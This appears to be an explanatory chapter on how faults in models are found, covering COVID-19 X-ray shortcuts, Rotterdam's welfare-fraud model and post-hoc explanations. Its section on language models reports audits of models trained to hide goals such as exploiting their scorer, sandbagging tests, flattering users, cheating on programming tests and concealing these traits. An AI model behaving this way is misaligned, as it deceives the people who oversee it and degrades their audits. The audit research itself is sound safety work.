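### Swapping the letters on an X-ray

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of network that other researchers had reported as accurate at detecting COVID-19. Those researchers had often taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave's team did the same, with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network could therefore classify the images by any consistent difference between the sources. It lost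 half of its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

To find out what it had learned, they used saliency maps, a post-hoc explanation highlighting the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers showing left or right, which looked different in the two sources.

The researchers then tested this with a version of input flipping, swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the reported statistics imply that only four raised the score more. The test used only one pair of images, but the effect is too large to dismiss easily.

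So a post-hoc explanation helped expose a serious fault. But DeGrave and colleagues already had good reason to suspect the image sources, and they changed the images to check what the maps suggested.

The researchers warn that testing at new hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in images from unfamiliar hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network can use sex as a clue and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

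Developers can also test the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each detect one suspected cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a detector can separate positive from negative images, the cue is available as a shortcut. In a public collection called COVIDx, both sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images. Three collections assembled by medical professionals had neither problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader set of automatic checks that flag images for people to review. Like counting the missing heart rates in the pneumonia records, these tests can reveal a fault without anyone opening the model. But each detector finds only the cue it was trained to detect, so someone has to think of that cue first.

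### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used a black-box model from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It added up the outputs of 500 decision trees with as many as nine questions each. Nobody could work out the effect of an input by reading all 500 trees, though each was readable on its own. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year.

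The reporters first compared the actual scores of groups in the training data, such as men and women. But if the women were younger and the model rated young people as riskier, women would score higher even if the model ignored sex. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They repeated this for all 315 inputs.

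The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, and people with money problems or addictions. Language skills also affected the score, and the Dutch human rights institute regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

Flipping inputs one at a time can't show how they combine, and 315 inputs make 49,455 pairs and more than five million groups of three. The reporters instead built profiles based partly on interviews with people the city had investigated. One profile was of a mother in financial difficulty, and another was of a migrant man in crowded housing in an ethnically mixed neighbourhood. Their scores rose as the reporters added these traits, and rose further when the reporters made the person young and gave them poor Dutch. This was a sensible way to choose combinations, but it could have missed a harmful one that no interview had suggested.

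WIRED, which worked on the investigation, concluded in a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Flipping these inputs changed people's scores, but that doesn't show whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. Checking that would have required data on who had actually committed fraud, which the city withheld. Amsterdam's audit of Smart Check had such data.

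The model was also barely useful. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called it "essentially random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). That is slightly harsh if the 50% figure is right, but seeing the weakness didn't require inspecting the model.

Access was the hardest part. The reporters spent nearly two years on the work and asked governments across Europe for similar models. Of the dozens of cities they asked, only Rotterdam handed over the model file. The city refused to release the training data, but then accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. Black-box testing still requires someone to run the model,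 whereas anyone can check a published points score without permission.

The city had written a program to check whether the model selected too many people from certain groups, but confirmed that it had not used the program. Other internal checks found bias that the city could not remove, and it suspended the model in 2021. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examined a black-box fraud model from a major Dutch city and identified five types of hazard. They concluded that several major hazards would have remained with an interpretable model, because the dangers extended to the institutions around the model.

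### Cues that nobody suspects

Post-hoc explanations are meant to help with the main weakness of testing by drawing attention to something the tester hadn't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do this, using image networks with faults the researchers had planted.

The researchers used a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate age from the images. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes. They counted the network as faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the class linked to the cue, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. This is input flipping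 again, and it reliably identified the faulty networks because the researchers knew which cue to add.

The explanations were less reliable. Maps of important pixels usually highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they often did so even when the network ignored it. On pictures of dogs, the simplest method's maps scored 0.71 for similarity to a perfect map of the tag when the network used the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably exposed a fault when the tester saw only images without the cue, and reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it.

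The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some knew about the possible cues and others did not. The median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely", were:

| Explanation | Not warned: sound network | Not warned: faulty network | Warned: sound network | Warned: faulty network |
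|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who hadn't been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty network. They are right that people didn't reject it, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But even without a warning, pixel maps and concept scores each lowered the median rating of the faulty network by a point compared with the sound one. They seem to have made people slightly suspicious, which could be useful if someone then investigated. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, stating in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues.

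Doctors may not gain much from such explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a pixel map. The improvement from the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

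For patients, it matters more whether an explanation helps a doctor reject bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases where the advice was correct. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to follow advice will improve their accuracy in such a study, but it could do harm when the advice is wrong.

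### Hidden behaviour in language models

Large language models have far too many weights for a person to read. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion, and reading them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years. To find a fault in such a model, people have to test its answers or use tools that interpret small parts of its internal calculations.

Researchers have tested this with blind audits, in which the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to hide its objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had different kinds of access to the model, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind helped. *AuditBench* also reports that in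 a later audit, by Taylor and colleagues, testing answers alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

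| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts the auditor wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

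The most successful tools used only the text sent to the model and its replies. They did much better when another model generated a wide range of prompts, which makes the results depend less on what one auditor thinks to try.

Some versions of the model praised everything that researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, showed them, but behaved normally with everyone else. The ordinary chat auditor rarely found this fault, because it appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic. Another tool makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it produced users who said they worked there. The auditor then made the same claim and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. None of the tools that examine the model's internal calculations helped find it.

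Those internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confessing. In one case, a sparse autoencoder detected features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The auditor still didn't work out what was wrong, just as people who saw the formula for the three-bathroom apartment missed its fault.

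The internal tools give partial and sometimes misleading summaries, so their poor results don't mean that reading every term of a model small enough to read would fail. The behaviours were planted by narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that faults that arise more diffusely may be harder to find. On the hardest group of versions, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a language model is safe.

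### The main cases compared

The last two columns of this table are judgements. "Testing" includes changing inputs and comparing predictions with outcomes, by someone with the necessary access and data. The judgements don't cover whether anyone would have run the test.

| Case | Kind of fault | How people found it | Was reading the model necessary? | Would testing have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
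| Asthma in the pneumonia model | True correlation, wrong for the use | Doctors saw the rule | No | Yes, by flipping every input and showing doctors the results |
| Missing heart rates in the pneumonia records | Recording artefact | Researchers investigated a flat curve | No, counting records is enough | Not with accuracy tests on the same records |
| Race in the kidney equation | Disputed correlation, wrong for the use | The formula named race | No, but it was the easiest way | Yes, by flipping race |
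| COMPAS | Unequal error rates, disputed as a fault | Reporters counted errors by race | No for the error rates, yes for the exact effect of age | Yes for the error rates |
| Hospital cost score | Badly chosen target | Researchers counted illnesses | No | Yes, but only with health records |
| Smart Check | Probably proxies for nationality | The city counted wrongful flags | No | Yes, and it did |
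| Cancer in the Transplant Benefit Score | Correlation from two different patient groups, wrong for the use | Staff counted liver offers | No | Yes, by entering one patient with and without cancer |
| Five-year cap in the Transplant Benefit Score | Badly chosen target | Patients read a description | No, the description was enough | Yes, by comparing patients of different ages |
| OxRec software | Software error | Inspectors compared the code with the published formula | Yes, to know the right answer | Only with the published formula for comparison |
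| Pneumonia X-ray network | Recording artefact | Researchers compared hospitals | No | Yes, and it did |
| COVID-19 X-ray networks | Recording artefact | Researchers used saliency maps and swapped markers | No | Yes, once someone suspected the markers |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Proxies for ethnicity, and direct use of sex | Reporters flipped inputs | No, but the list of inputs helped | Yes for the effect on scores, no for wrongful flags without outcome data |
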